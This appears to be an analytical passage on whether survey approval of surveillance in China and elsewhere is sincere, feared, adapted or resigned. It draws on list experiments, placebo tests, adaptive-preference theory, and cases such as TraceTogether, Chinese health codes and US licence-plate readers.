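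People can hide an opinion by lying or by not giving one. Eck, Hatz and colleagues (2021), in *Evade and Deceive?*, place responses to state surveillance on a spectrum from evasion to deception, including opting out, self-censorship and falsifying one's preferences. Evasion is easier for survey researchers to notice because it leaves questions unanswered. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, uses "don't know" and "no answer" responses to estimate that roughly 10 percent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in surveys. Older people, women, people with little schooling and those outside the Communist Party give these responses more often.

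Skipped questions are a poor measure of lying, though. Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, compared four earlier studies of Chinese survey data and found that better-off, better-educated city dwellers were less likely to skip sensitive questions but more likely to falsify their answers. Some people who skip a question about democracy or human rights may not know how to answer it.

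Fear is not the only reason respondents might overstate their support. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China and warns that respondents sometimes treat a questionnaire as an exam and look for the standard answer. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. But people who open a survey link on their phones don't know who will read their answers, so they may be cautious anyway.

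### How a list experiment works

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent stating it. It has four steps:

1. The researchers divide the respondents at random into a control group and a treatment group.
2. Each person in the control group sees a short list of harmless statements, usually three or four, and reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones.
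3. Each person in the treatment group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added, and also reports only a number.
4. The researchers subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

Because the lists were assigned at random, the two groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. Any difference between the averages beyond random variation must come from the sensitive statement.

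In an example with invented numbers, the control group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.25. The difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell from an individual answer of "two" whether that person agrees with it.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the answers to the harmless statements add noise. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the standard deviations of their counts are 0.85 and 0.95. The standard error of the difference is √(0.85²/1,000 + 0.95²/1,000), or about 0.04. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points. If all 2,000 people had answered a direct question and 94 percent had agreed, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/2,000), or about 1 point. A list experiment would need around 115,000 people to be that precise. With 2,000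 people, it can distinguish a gap of 29 points from chance, but not a gap of 5.

The method also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others, and that people count honestly once they have seen it. The second assumption fails most easily at the ends of the scale. If the sensitive statement is "I support the president", someone who agrees with nothing on the list would have to answer zero, which would reveal that she does not support the president. Researchers call this a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem for someone who agrees with everything, and it matters when agreeing is the dangerous answer. To avoid both, researchers choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

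### Support for China's leaders

In a study Truex discusses, Carter, Carter and Schick, political scientists at the University of Southern California, surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others in November. They set quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. They first asked about the leadership directly and then put the same statements into lists.

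About 94 percent of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70 percent in the list experiment. Agreement that the government works for the people also fell in the list experiment, from over 90 percent to about 65 percent, and agreement that China's system of government is the best fell from between 85 and 89 percent to just over 50 percent.

The researchers also asked why people would not join a protest. The share giving fear as the reason rose from 8 percent in direct answers to nearly 40 percent in the list experiment. These figures are not fully comparable. The 8 percent is a share of the 64 percent who had said they would not protest, or about 5 percent of everyone. The direct question also made people choose between fear of the consequences and support for the government's policies, while the lists presented the two reasons separately, so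 someone with both motives could agree with both. Part of the rise is therefore due to the difference in how the questions were posed, and part to people admitting more when their individual answers were hidden.

The paper gives two figures for the average overstatement of support, 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. The university's summary, from USC Dornsife, gives "up to 28.5". The rounded percentages for the three statements about the regime imply an average of roughly 28 to 32 points, so 28.5 is probably the average and 25.5 an error.

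Most other studies have found smaller gaps, some of them much smaller. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users between April and June 2018, soon after China removed the term limit for its president. For questions about trust, the harmless items on their lists were neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Trust in the central government was 90.4 percent when they asked directly and 76.7 percent when they used a list. The figures for local government were 72.3 and 67 percent.

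Li and colleagues used a much larger, nationwide face-to-face household survey from 2015. In the 74 prefectures they analysed, 12,156 people answered a list question about doctors, scientists, teachers, lawyers and, in the treatment group, county or district officials. By this measure 23.4 percent trusted the officials, compared with 37.8 percent who said so when asked directly in a separate national survey a year earlier. The gap is approximate because the two surveys used different questions and Li and colleagues had to decide which scores on a scale from 0 to 10 counted as trust.

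The table sets these results beside three earlier ones that Nicholson and Huang review.

| Study | Method and date of the list experiment | Subject | Stated support minus list estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, 2012–13 | Central government | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | Face to face, 2015 | County or district officials | 14 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online, published 2018 | National leaders or central government | 28 |
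| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online, published 2019 | National leaders or central government | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Local government | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Central government | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Removing the president's term limit | 23 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Leader, government and system | 28.5 (or 25.5) |

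Carter and colleagues describe Tang's study as having found no falsification at all. This differs little from the 4-point gap he found, which is well within the margin of error of most list experiments. They also doubt that his respondents felt anonymous. Some of his harmless items were easy to check, such as attending a sports match once a week, and people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count on their fingers. The gap may therefore be small because the list didn't hide answers well enough for people to be honest, or because people were franker in 2012, before Xi had consolidated his power.

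The term limit is the clearest case of a hidden majority. Among people who took a side when Nicholson and Huang asked them directly, 59.6 percent supported removing it, but in the list experiment about 37 percent did. Of those who chose "neither support nor oppose", 44 percent supported removal in the list experiment, so more than half of the neutral answers probably came from people who did not support it. This gives some backing to Kostka's practice of counting neutral Chinese respondents as doubters, at least on a question that dangerous.

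Nicholson and Huang also asked about self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behaviour to make a good impression. People with a strong habit of self-monitoring overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that expressing trust is partly good manners in China. Self-monitoring made no difference on the term limit, where Nicholson and Huang think fear outweighed everything else. People on high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people on low incomes did not, which fits the idea that people with more to lose are more careful.

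### Han and minority respondents

Fear should be greatest among the people the state treats worst. In the surveys by Carter and colleagues, support for Xi measured by list experiment was about 20 points higher among the Han, China's ethnic majority, than among minorities. Direct answers showed no such gap, and in June 2020 minority respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely than the Han to say they supported the leadership. The researchers conclude that minorities hide their views more because they are more afraid.

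The appendix shows that the gap in direct answers reversed in November, when Han respondents were 3 to 6 points more likely than minorities to express support, although the article calls the June pattern consistent. The gap in the list estimates was still much wider than the gap in direct answers, so the conclusion still holds, but the minority samples are small. About 12 percent of the June sample, or some 240 people, belonged to a minority, which leaves about 120 for each version of the list. With the standard deviations from the illustrative example, the margin of error for an estimate from a group that size would be about 23 points.

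The category "minority" also includes groups living under very different conditions. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately sampled Tibetans or Uyghurs, who live under some of the heaviest policing in the country. Weighting cannot fix this, because it only changes how much each respondent's answers count. The national surveys of acceptance have the same gap, so they underrepresent people where surveillance is most intense.

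### Russia and the Castro test

One team has used list experiments in Russia both to support the polls and to warn against the method. For *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked Russians in early 2015 how many politicians on a list they supported. In January the average was 1.11 for a list of three and 1.92 for the same list with Vladimir Putin added, which puts his support at 81 percent. When asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. The 5-point gap was too small to count as evidence of lying.

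When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap had widened to between 9 and 23 points (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). Russia had become more repressive in the meantime, so greater fear was the obvious explanation. To test this, they used placebo lists, which contain a figure nobody has reason to lie about. Their main placebo was Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba, and they also used the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist candidate.

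| Figure and date | Direct question (percent) | List experiment (percent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of leaders | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022, list of leaders | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of statements | 84 | 55 | 29 |
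| Castro, June 2022, list of statements | 54 | 23 | 31 |

Russians have little reason to pretend to admire Castro. If the list estimate falls as far short of stated support for him as it does for Putin, the shortfall probably comes from the lists. This is called artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. People skimming four items may be more likely to miss one than people skimming three, so subtracting the shorter list's average count from the longer list's makes the added item look less popular than it is.

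Frye and colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated. If he was not, Russians must have hidden their views of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin to a similar degree. They must also have been open about their views of Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader arrested in January 2021, because his support was about 20 percent by either method.

The Navalny result also complicates their interpretation, as they partly acknowledge. If list experiments understate support for every politician, Navalny's real support must have been well above 20 percent, and many Russians were hiding it. People afraid to admit supporting Navalny had much the same reason to claim they supported Putin.

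### Whether the objections explain the Chinese result

Carter and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound on support for the Communist Party, because some respondents may have feared online surveillance even when they only had to report a number. That is true if leftover fear is the only error. Artificial deflation would lower the estimates, so if it was present, real support could be higher than estimated.

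The Russian figures make it a serious possibility that the Chinese result came from a population that answered every direct question honestly. The Chinese lists mixed the sensitive item with harmless statements, such as that being frugal is a virtue. In Russia, lists of statements produced the largest shortfalls, 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. The average Chinese gap was 28.5 points, and the Chinese surveys included no placebo that would rule out this explanation.

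But deflation does not occur everywhere. Frye and colleagues, whose interviewers used tablets, cite another Russian experiment, with online samples, in which the list inflated support for Putin. Ostwald and Riambau (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, found inflation in a face-to-face survey in Singapore, though only among people with little education. They argue that people may report a higher number simply because the list is longer. The Chinese respondents in 2020 were also online, and if their lists inflated support, the real figure would be lower than 65 to 70 percent.

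Inattention is a separate problem because people who answer randomly produce an estimate of 50 percent whatever the subject. Random picks from 0 to 3 average 1.5 and random picks from 0 to 4 average 2, and the difference of 0.5 is read as 50 percent. Random answers therefore pull both high and low figures towards 50. All the main Chinese results moved in this direction, with support for Xi falling from 94 percent and fear of protesting rising from 8 percent. To test for inattention, Carter and colleagues asked three harmless questions directly and later put the same three in a list. About half the respondents failed the test.

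Random answering could in principle explain much of the gap, but two results count against it. If two thirds of respondents answered at random, a true figure of 94 percent would appear as 65. A quarter of the random answerers would pass the test by luck, so half of the whole sample would fail it. Both numbers match what the researchers found. But removing everyone who failed would then have raised the estimate to about 79 percent, and Carter and colleagues report that it made no substantive difference. Random answering on that scale would also have left support for the system of government at about 62 percent, well above the just over 50 percent estimated from the lists.

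Li and colleagues answer this objection more cleanly. Their list estimate fell from 37.8 to 23.4 percent, away from 50, so random answers cannot explain the drop, though deflation still could. Floor and ceiling effects seem to matter less. Carter and colleagues estimate that these effects distorted at most about 8 percent of the answers about Xi, and correcting for them changed little.

The best evidence that Chinese respondents conceal something comes from comparisons within one survey. Nicholson and Huang used the same four harmless items for the central and the local government, so an undercount caused by the method itself should have affected both about equally. The gap was 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 for the local one. With 1,602 respondents in three groups, that difference of about 8 points could still be chance. But it is also what we would expect if people are more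 careful about the more powerful body, and minority respondents' answers in 2020 point in the same direction.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined 30 years of list experiments. Carter and colleagues quote them as finding, across 21 studies, that people overstate support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average. Frye and colleagues put the number of studies at 34, perhaps because they count individual experiments. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten misstated numbers in the article's results text and states that none of them changes a conclusion. Any inflation or deflation in the original list experiments also affects the average, so it is the typical gap between direct questions and list experiments and only a rough measure of lying.

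Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly overstate support for the Communist Party, and also that the party has broad support. Both claims seem right. The studies differ on the size of the overstatement but hardly at all on its direction, and even the lowest estimates put support for Xi above half. The studies don't show that a quarter or more of the Chinese population lies to pollsters.

### What carries over to questions about surveillance

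All of these experiments concern leaders and governments. There seems to be no published list experiment on what citizens think of cameras, facial recognition or social credit. The closest is *Hidden Topics* (2026), which ran list experiments on AI language models. Mass surveillance had the largest effect of any sensitive topic and was the only one that both Gemini and GPT-5 endorsed in plain yes-or-no questions. These findings are about the models, so they don't help estimate how many people in China are afraid to say they oppose surveillance.

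People may conceal less about a camera network than about the president, because it is a less dangerous subject. The Chinese press has criticised some uses of facial recognition, and respondents in direct surveys object quite freely to certain kinds of surveillance. The smaller gap for local government also suggests that people conceal less when asked about subjects further from the top leadership.

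There is also reason to expect more concealment, because respondents who think the state reads what people write online have a reason not to object to this in an online form. People who have never thought about it will answer frankly. The question therefore tends to undercount the objections it is supposed to measure, and a list experiment doesn't fully solve this if respondents distrust the form itself.

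*When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) gives indirect evidence on how much fear shapes these answers. It reports two online survey experiments conducted in China in spring 2023, each with more than 1,000 people. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, to repress dissidents, or both. All participants then rated cameras in public areas, cameras in residential compounds, smartphone location tracking and the monitoring of smartphone use.

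Most people accepted both kinds of camera, but far fewer supported the two smartphone measures. Reading about state control lowered support for all four, especially the more intrusive ones. If fear were the main reason for approval, the texts should have raised stated support, because people who have just read about the repression of dissidents have more reason to claim they approve. The same argument applies to the students who became less supportive of social credit after reading about a punished critic. Some participants may still have hidden their disapproval, in which case support fell by more than was measured.

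Concealment can also distort researchers' explanations for acceptance. Li and colleagues found that people with health insurance or a public pension reported more trust in county officials than people without these benefits when asked directly. In the list experiment this connection disappeared, and for health insurance it was weakly negative. The link between trust in government and acceptance of surveillance also rests on direct answers, so it is open to the same doubt.

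### Someone else in the room

The best evidence on whether people hide their views of surveillance comes from data on who else was present at the interview. World Values Survey interviewers usually question people at home, where relatives or neighbours may be listening. In a master's thesis, *A Multilevel Analysis of the Relationship Between Survey-Interview Privacy and the Expression*, Goldstein-Greenwood (2021) used the survey's data from 47 countries to test whether people were less likely to oppose government surveillance when someone other than the interviewer could follow their answers.

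Goldstein-Greenwood's thesis reports tentative evidence that people were more guarded when others were present at the interview. People interviewed in private were more likely to oppose surveillance and to say they lacked confidence in the courts and the government. But privacy was not randomly assigned, and homes where a private interview is hard to hold differ from other homes in many ways. Goldstein-Greenwood adjusted for the plausible differences, but the result is still a correlation.

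If people answer differently when a relative is listening, that does not show that they fear the state. A respondent may keep quiet in front of a mother-in-law just to avoid an argument. *Bystanders and response bias in face-to-face surveys in Africa* found that listeners pushed answers towards what is socially acceptable, even on questions that were not sensitive, and that listeners from outside the family had a substantial effect. They also made people say "don't know" more often.

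The thesis matters for the figures on China and Singapore because the finding that 82 percent of Chinese respondents accept public cameras comes from the World Values Survey. If a listening relative can soften some answers about surveillance, an official-looking interviewer with a tablet may do the same, and researchers can't remove the interviewer from a face-to-face survey to check. Online surveys avoid this problem, but they leave a digital trace, which may worry some people more.

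### How much of the approval could be false

Without a list experiment on surveillance, the best available method is to subtract the gaps found in studies of leaders and governments from stated approval of surveillance. Subtracting 5 points, the gap for local government, from the 80 percent who approved of social credit in 2018 leaves 75 percent. Subtracting 14, the gap for the central government and the average for authoritarian regimes, leaves 66. Subtracting 28.5, the largest Chinese estimate, leaves 51.5. The table applies the same subtractions to three other Chinese results from the surveys described earlier.

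| Chinese result | Stated (percent) | Less 5 points | Less 14 points | Less 28.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of social credit, 2018 | 80 | 75 | 66 | 51.5 |
| Government should have the right to film public places, 2018 | 82 | 77 | 68 | 53.5 |
| Government should have the right to monitor e-mail and internet use, 2018 | 61 | 56 | 47 | 32.5 |
| Accept government use of facial recognition, 2019 | 51 | 46 | 37 | 22.5 |

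These figures assume that people conceal as much about surveillance as about their rulers, but they may conceal less or more. The figures also depend on how the concealed share is subtracted. Li and colleagues' comparison removed 38 percent of the stated trust in county officials, and removing the same proportion from the approval of social credit would leave it at just under 50 percent.

For social credit, the deductions of 5 and 14 points are the most reasonable. Nicholson and Huang did their fieldwork in the same spring as Kostka, with a similar sample of internet users, and social credit is closer to ordinary government business than to the question of how long Xi may rule. The deduction of 28.5 points would mean that almost as many people faked their approval as said they approved "somewhat". It comes from questions about Xi and the political system, asked in a list format that undercounted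 badly in Russia.

Social credit and public cameras keep majority support after every deduction in the table, but the smaller majorities are lost after some of them. Just over half of Chinese respondents accepted government use of facial recognition, so support would fall below half if 5 points of it came from people concealing their real views.

Concealment could also change how China compares with other countries. After a deduction of 14 points, 68 percent of Chinese respondents would accept public cameras, about the same as the 66 percent in Singapore and in the United States. If Singaporeans and Americans all answered frankly, almost all of China's lead would then come from insincere answers. For e-mail monitoring, acceptance in China would be 32.5 percent even after the largest deduction, still above Singapore's 26 percent, so fear on the scale anyone has measured cannot explain the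 whole difference between the two countries.

A list experiment can only detect views that people hold but hide. Someone who has come to like surveillance cameras because she no longer imagines a street without them would count them among the things she supports, so correcting for fear would not change her answer.

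## Whether acceptance is adaptation or resignation

Someone who has come to like cameras because she no longer imagines a street without them sincerely approves of them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined attitudes like hers in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's reading, the fox really has stopped wanting the grapes, but only because he can't get them.

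An adaptive preference is one that someone forms by adjusting, often without noticing, to the options available. Elster traces it to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. When people can't get what they want, the wish sometimes fades by itself, and the discomfort ends. A resident who once minded being filmed on her way to work may believe some years later that privacy in the street never mattered much to her.

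### Fear, learning and self-discipline

A frightened respondent still holds her old opinion but hides it. She might reveal it in a list experiment or to a friend. An adapted respondent has changed her opinion, so she has no hidden one to reveal.

Learning is harder to separate from adaptation, because in both cases people sincerely change their minds. Elster's test is whether the change would reverse if their circumstances did. Suppose a villager moves to the city and comes to prefer city life. If she moves back and soon prefers the village again, her preferences had only adapted to her circumstances. If she still prefers the city, she has learned something about it. Similarly, a resident who opposed cameras until the police used one to find her stolen car has learned something, and she would miss the cameras if the council took them down. A resident who had only adapted to them would get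 used to their absence just as easily.

People can also reshape their wishes on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less, and someone might decide that worrying about cameras is a waste of energy and work at not minding them. Elster sees nothing wrong with this, because the person chooses it. He also thinks that people who plan their character tend to learn to value what they have, while people like the fox tend to belittle what they can't have.

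### Adaptation among deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen thought adaptation was a problem for measuring welfare by asking people how satisfied they are. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 percent of widows, although widows there were generally more deprived. Sen took this to mean that the widows had learned to expect very little.

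In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. After a government programme told them what they were missing, they became much less content. Adaptation is therefore reversible, at least when people learn that something better is possible.

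The philosopher Serene Khader warns against using this idea to dismiss what deprived people say. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference harmfully adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Even then, she denies that the person has lost the ability to judge. A woman who puts up with an unfair arrangement may know it is unfair and have made the best bargain open to her.

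Khader's warning applies to surveys of surveillance. A Chinese shopkeeper may want cameras because the local police ignore complaints that come without footage. That is a sensible choice among poor options and can be explained without a theory of adaptation. Two thirds of Americans also accepted public cameras in the World Values Survey, and few commentators call them victims of adaptation. Applying the label only to Chinese respondents requires evidence beyond their approval.

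### Two towns with the same approval rate

Imagine two towns, Alder and Brook, with the same cameras, the same crime rate and the same 80 percent approval. Alder's residents voted for their cameras and can vote to remove them. The national police installed Brook's cameras, and residents there have no way to remove them.

The residents of Alder could have had the cameras removed at any time, so they can't have talked themselves into liking them because they were stuck with them. Elster makes the general point that if a person is free to do something and also free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. Necessity might have shaped approval in Brook, where residents could not remove the cameras, but they might also approve for the same reasons as Alder's residents, such as fewer burglaries. The approval rate is the same in either case, so it cannot show which explanation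 is right.

It would help to give Brook a vote too, and to measure approval again once people were used to the idea that the cameras could be removed. If approval stayed near 80 percent, it probably never depended on the lack of a choice. If it fell to 50 percent, some of the earlier approval probably did, although the campaign before the vote might also have lowered approval by teaching people things they hadn't known.

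Having a vote does not protect Alder's residents from every kind of adaptation, since they may approve out of habit. And a vote gives people a chance to refuse only if they believe the council would obey the result.

### Putting up with surveillance

Some residents of Brook might dislike the cameras but stop thinking about them because they see no way to remove them. This would be digital resignation, which means putting up with data collection one dislikes because resistance seems useless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow call it a rational response to surveillance by companies and argue that routine business practices encourage the feeling of helplessness.

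The idea of resignation began as an answer to marketers, who say that people give up their data because they think the discounts are worth it. This is the same argument as the privacy calculus. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Resigned to Giving Up Personal Data, Study Finds* reports a survey by Joseph Turow and two colleagues, which found that most Americans who gave companies their data in return for discounts did so because they believed that marketers would collect it anyway. The survey also found that ignorance of how digital commerce works did not explain their behaviour.

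Turow and his colleagues count people as resigned if they agree both that they want control over what marketers can learn about them and that they have come to accept having little control. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that the share of Americans who are resigned rose from 58 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2022. The later figure comes from a survey of 2,014 adults by Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), published in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. The survey also tested respondents with 17 true-or-false statements about data collection. It found that 71 percent knew a website can record the behaviour of unregistered visitors, but only 52 percent knew a company can tell when someone has opened its e-mail.

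Resigned people accept data collection in one sense of the word. When Kostka and colleagues asked people in four countries whether they "accept or oppose" facial recognition, a resigned respondent could honestly have ticked "somewhat accept". The survey in which 75 percent of Chinese respondents wanted an alternative to face scans suggests that there may be many such people. The American figures on resignation concern companies, though, and don't necessarily apply to the state, since people can delete an app more easily than they can avoid public streets.

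Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, studied attitudes to state surveillance in Britain after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much communication American and British intelligence agencies were collecting. They held focus groups and interviewed political activists. People felt uneasy about the surveillance, but they understood little of it and doubted that they could do anything about it. Dencik and Cable adapted Mark Fisher's term "capitalist realism" to call this "surveillance realism", in which people are uneasy about surveillance but treat it as normal and can hardly imagine an alternative.

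Surveillance realism, in which surveillance seems so normal that people lose sight of any alternative, lies between resignation and adaptation. Resigned people still know what they would prefer. People who have lost sight of any alternative may eventually stop wanting one, and then they have adapted. Focus groups can show that some people think this way, but not how many.

### What to expect from each explanation

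These explanations lead to different expectations about how opinion changes over time, as the table sets out.

| If approval comes from | After installation | After news of misuse | When people get a real chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judgement of the system | It depends on how well the system works | It falls if the misuse matters to people | People vote or act on their opinion |
| Adaptation | It rises with time, even if the system works badly | It hardly changes | Most people keep the system |
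| Resignation | People comply but say they dislike the system when asked clearly | Dislike grows, but behaviour stays the same | Hidden opposition comes into the open |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Approval may rise after installation because people have learned that the system works, and it may survive bad news because people already knew the risks and didn't mind them. The most useful cases are therefore systems that work badly, systems whose terms suddenly change, and systems that people unexpectedly become able to reject.

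Britain's street cameras disappointed some residents. Martin Gill and Angela Spriggs evaluated 13 camera schemes for the Home Office, the British interior ministry, in 2005. Only two showed a statistically significant fall in crime compared with similar areas. Gill and Spriggs also surveyed residents before and after installation, and support fell in most areas, though a clear majority stayed in favour. The residents seem to have judged the cameras by their results. However, the second survey came fairly soon after installation, and people may need longer to adapt.

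A much smaller study in Finland followed the same people throughout. Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) put cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households for six months and recorded the residents' use of computers and phones. The participants gradually got used to the surveillance even if they opposed it, and they found ways to avoid it. Since their opposition remained, this looks more like resignation than adaptation, but people who volunteer to have cameras in their homes are not typical.

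Over longer periods, researchers mostly have to compare separate surveys of different people. In 2015, 57 percent of Americans found it unacceptable for their government to monitor citizens' communications. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,003 citizens, 60 percent found it unacceptable for the government to monitor citizens' online activity. The small rise isn't meaningful because the questions differ, but there is no sign that people got used to surveillance over those 11 years. The 2026 respondents had noticed it, since 76 percent thought surveillance had increased over the past 25 years and about a third thought the government was using facial recognition on them personally. A quarter had held back a post or message for fear the government might see it.

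### TraceTogether in Singapore

Most people in Singapore were already using TraceTogether, the country's contact tracing programme, when they learned that the police could obtain its data. The programme used an app or a small token that recorded by Bluetooth which other devices came near it. Gomez (2023), in *Singapore under the Pandemic*, recounts that the government promised to use the data only for health purposes. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in one case. By then nearly four fifths of residents had the app or a token.

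The disclosure caused an outcry, and within a month parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offences, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping.

Gomez, who directs the Asia Centre, a research institute, and is a strong critic of Singapore's government, argues that the pandemic made surveillance a normal part of life. He cites Institute of Policy Studies surveys in which, he says, more people in 2021 agreed that TraceTogether should be compulsory, and respondents in 2022 said they would keep using it although infections were falling. If so, approval rose with use and persisted after the disclosure, as one would expect if people had adapted.

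But someone who judged TraceTogether by its terms also had reasons to keep approving of it. The new law quickly dealt with much of the complaint. The programme also became the way into shopping centres and restaurants in 2021, so people who wanted it to be compulsory may mainly have wanted the city to reopen. The surveys questioned different people each time, and nobody could ask about TraceTogether before it existed. Gomez also counts the 49 percent who agreed with phone tracking in 2020 as part of the trend, although that question was not about TraceTogether.

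Gomez says that Singaporeans came to see surveillance as in their own interest, that they censor themselves, and that constant surveillance makes them uneasy. These explanations are not quite consistent, because someone who censors herself still holds the opinion she is hiding and so has not adapted. All three could be true of different people, but the surveys he cites can't show how many people each one describes.

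In February 2023 the government declared the pandemic over and let people uninstall the app and return their tokens. They could now refuse, but we can infer little about their attitudes from whether they did, because by then hardly anyone had a reason to keep a contact tracing app.

### Health codes in China

China's health codes went much further than TraceTogether. From February 2020, apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on factors such as travel, contacts and test results. People needed a green code to enter shops or use public transport, and a red one could mean quarantine. Approval was high at first. In Kostka's 2020 survey, 19 percent of Chinese respondents opposed contact tracing apps or were neutral about them.

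In May 2020 health officials in Hangzhou, one of the first cities to use Covid health codes, suggested turning the code into a permanent personal score that would reflect sleep, exercise and drinking. The idea drew hostile reactions online and went no further. Many of the objectors had presumably been scanning their codes every day without complaint, so they seem to have accepted the codes only for the emergency.

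In June 2022 people learned that officials could misuse the codes. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen their customers' savings, and some depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. They found that their codes had turned red, although they had no known contact with the virus. The city's investigation found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and the authorities punished five of those officials. The case drew wide criticism, even from commentators who usually defend the government.

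That November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had kept them from escaping. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities and on many university campuses. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper. In December the government dropped most of its pandemic rules and switched off the national app that recorded people's travel.

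After almost three years of using health codes daily, many Chinese citizens could still picture life without them and were ready to take risks to get it back. This is evidence against the idea that compulsory surveillance soon makes people forget the alternative. It fits resignation better than adaptation, since people complied for years and some spoke out once they saw others doing so. But people may also have accepted the codes when they helped cities reopen in 2020, then changed their minds by late 2022, when the codes had become part of a system of lockdowns that seemed to have no end.

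But the protesters were a tiny part of the population, and they were mainly protesting against lockdowns. No published survey seems to have asked the same people about the codes in 2020 and again in 2022, so nobody knows whether or when the 81 percent who approved at first changed their minds.

### Licence-plate readers in the United States

American towns are the closest comparison to Alder, because local governments usually buy their own surveillance equipment and can cancel the contract. Seets (2026) explains in *What We Know* that automated licence-plate readers photograph every passing plate, and that software can combine the images to reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks. The main supplier, Flock Safety, was founded in 2017 and now has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States.

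A majority of Americans supported automated police license plate readers in 2025. Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* reports that by August 2026, 46 percent opposed them in their communities and 38 percent supported them, according to a YouGov survey of 20,000 people shared with The Washington Post.

In between, the press had reported that police officers were using the cameras to follow people they knew. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) mentions an officer in Arizona suspected of tracking his wife. The press also reported a search for a woman who had had an abortion. By September, 61 percent of Americans had heard about the cameras, according to Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026).

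The size of the reversal is uncertain because the polls differ. In July Cygnal (2026), a polling firm that works mostly for Republicans, found 56 percent in favour. In September Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found opponents ahead by 23 points with 17 percent unsure, or about 53 percent against and 30 percent for. The wording may explain some of the gap, since Cygnal asked about "automatic license plate readers" and Navigator Research about "Flock cameras", a brand that many people now associate with scandal. Still, the surveys from August and September all found more opponents than supporters.

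American support for the cameras fell as they spread, soon after people learned something bad about them. Adaptation should have made support grow, so the fall fits better with people judging the system. The 2025 majority may not have thought much about the cameras, though, because many people had probably never noticed a plate reader, much as most residents of Chinese pilot cities had never noticed their social credit scheme.

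The best evidence that people were judging the cameras by the terms of their use comes from the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a survey of 1,435 adults. In the survey, 54.4 percent opposed police use of the readers in their community and 34.6 percent supported it. But 88.3 percent accepted the readers for finding missing or abducted children, compared with 17.7 percent for monitoring protests. Respondents also picked the safeguards that would most raise their confidence, choosing independent audits most often. If the police adopted the safeguards they picked, 57.5 percent said their support would increase and only 2.9 percent said it would fall.

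The institute also showed people accurate but one-sided arguments about the readers, which shifted opinion by only about 4 points against the readers or 3 points in favour. Most Americans had already heard these arguments in the news, which could explain the small shifts without the stubbornness one expects of adapted preferences. The text about a punished critic had a larger effect on Chinese students' support for social credit, probably because it told many of them something new.

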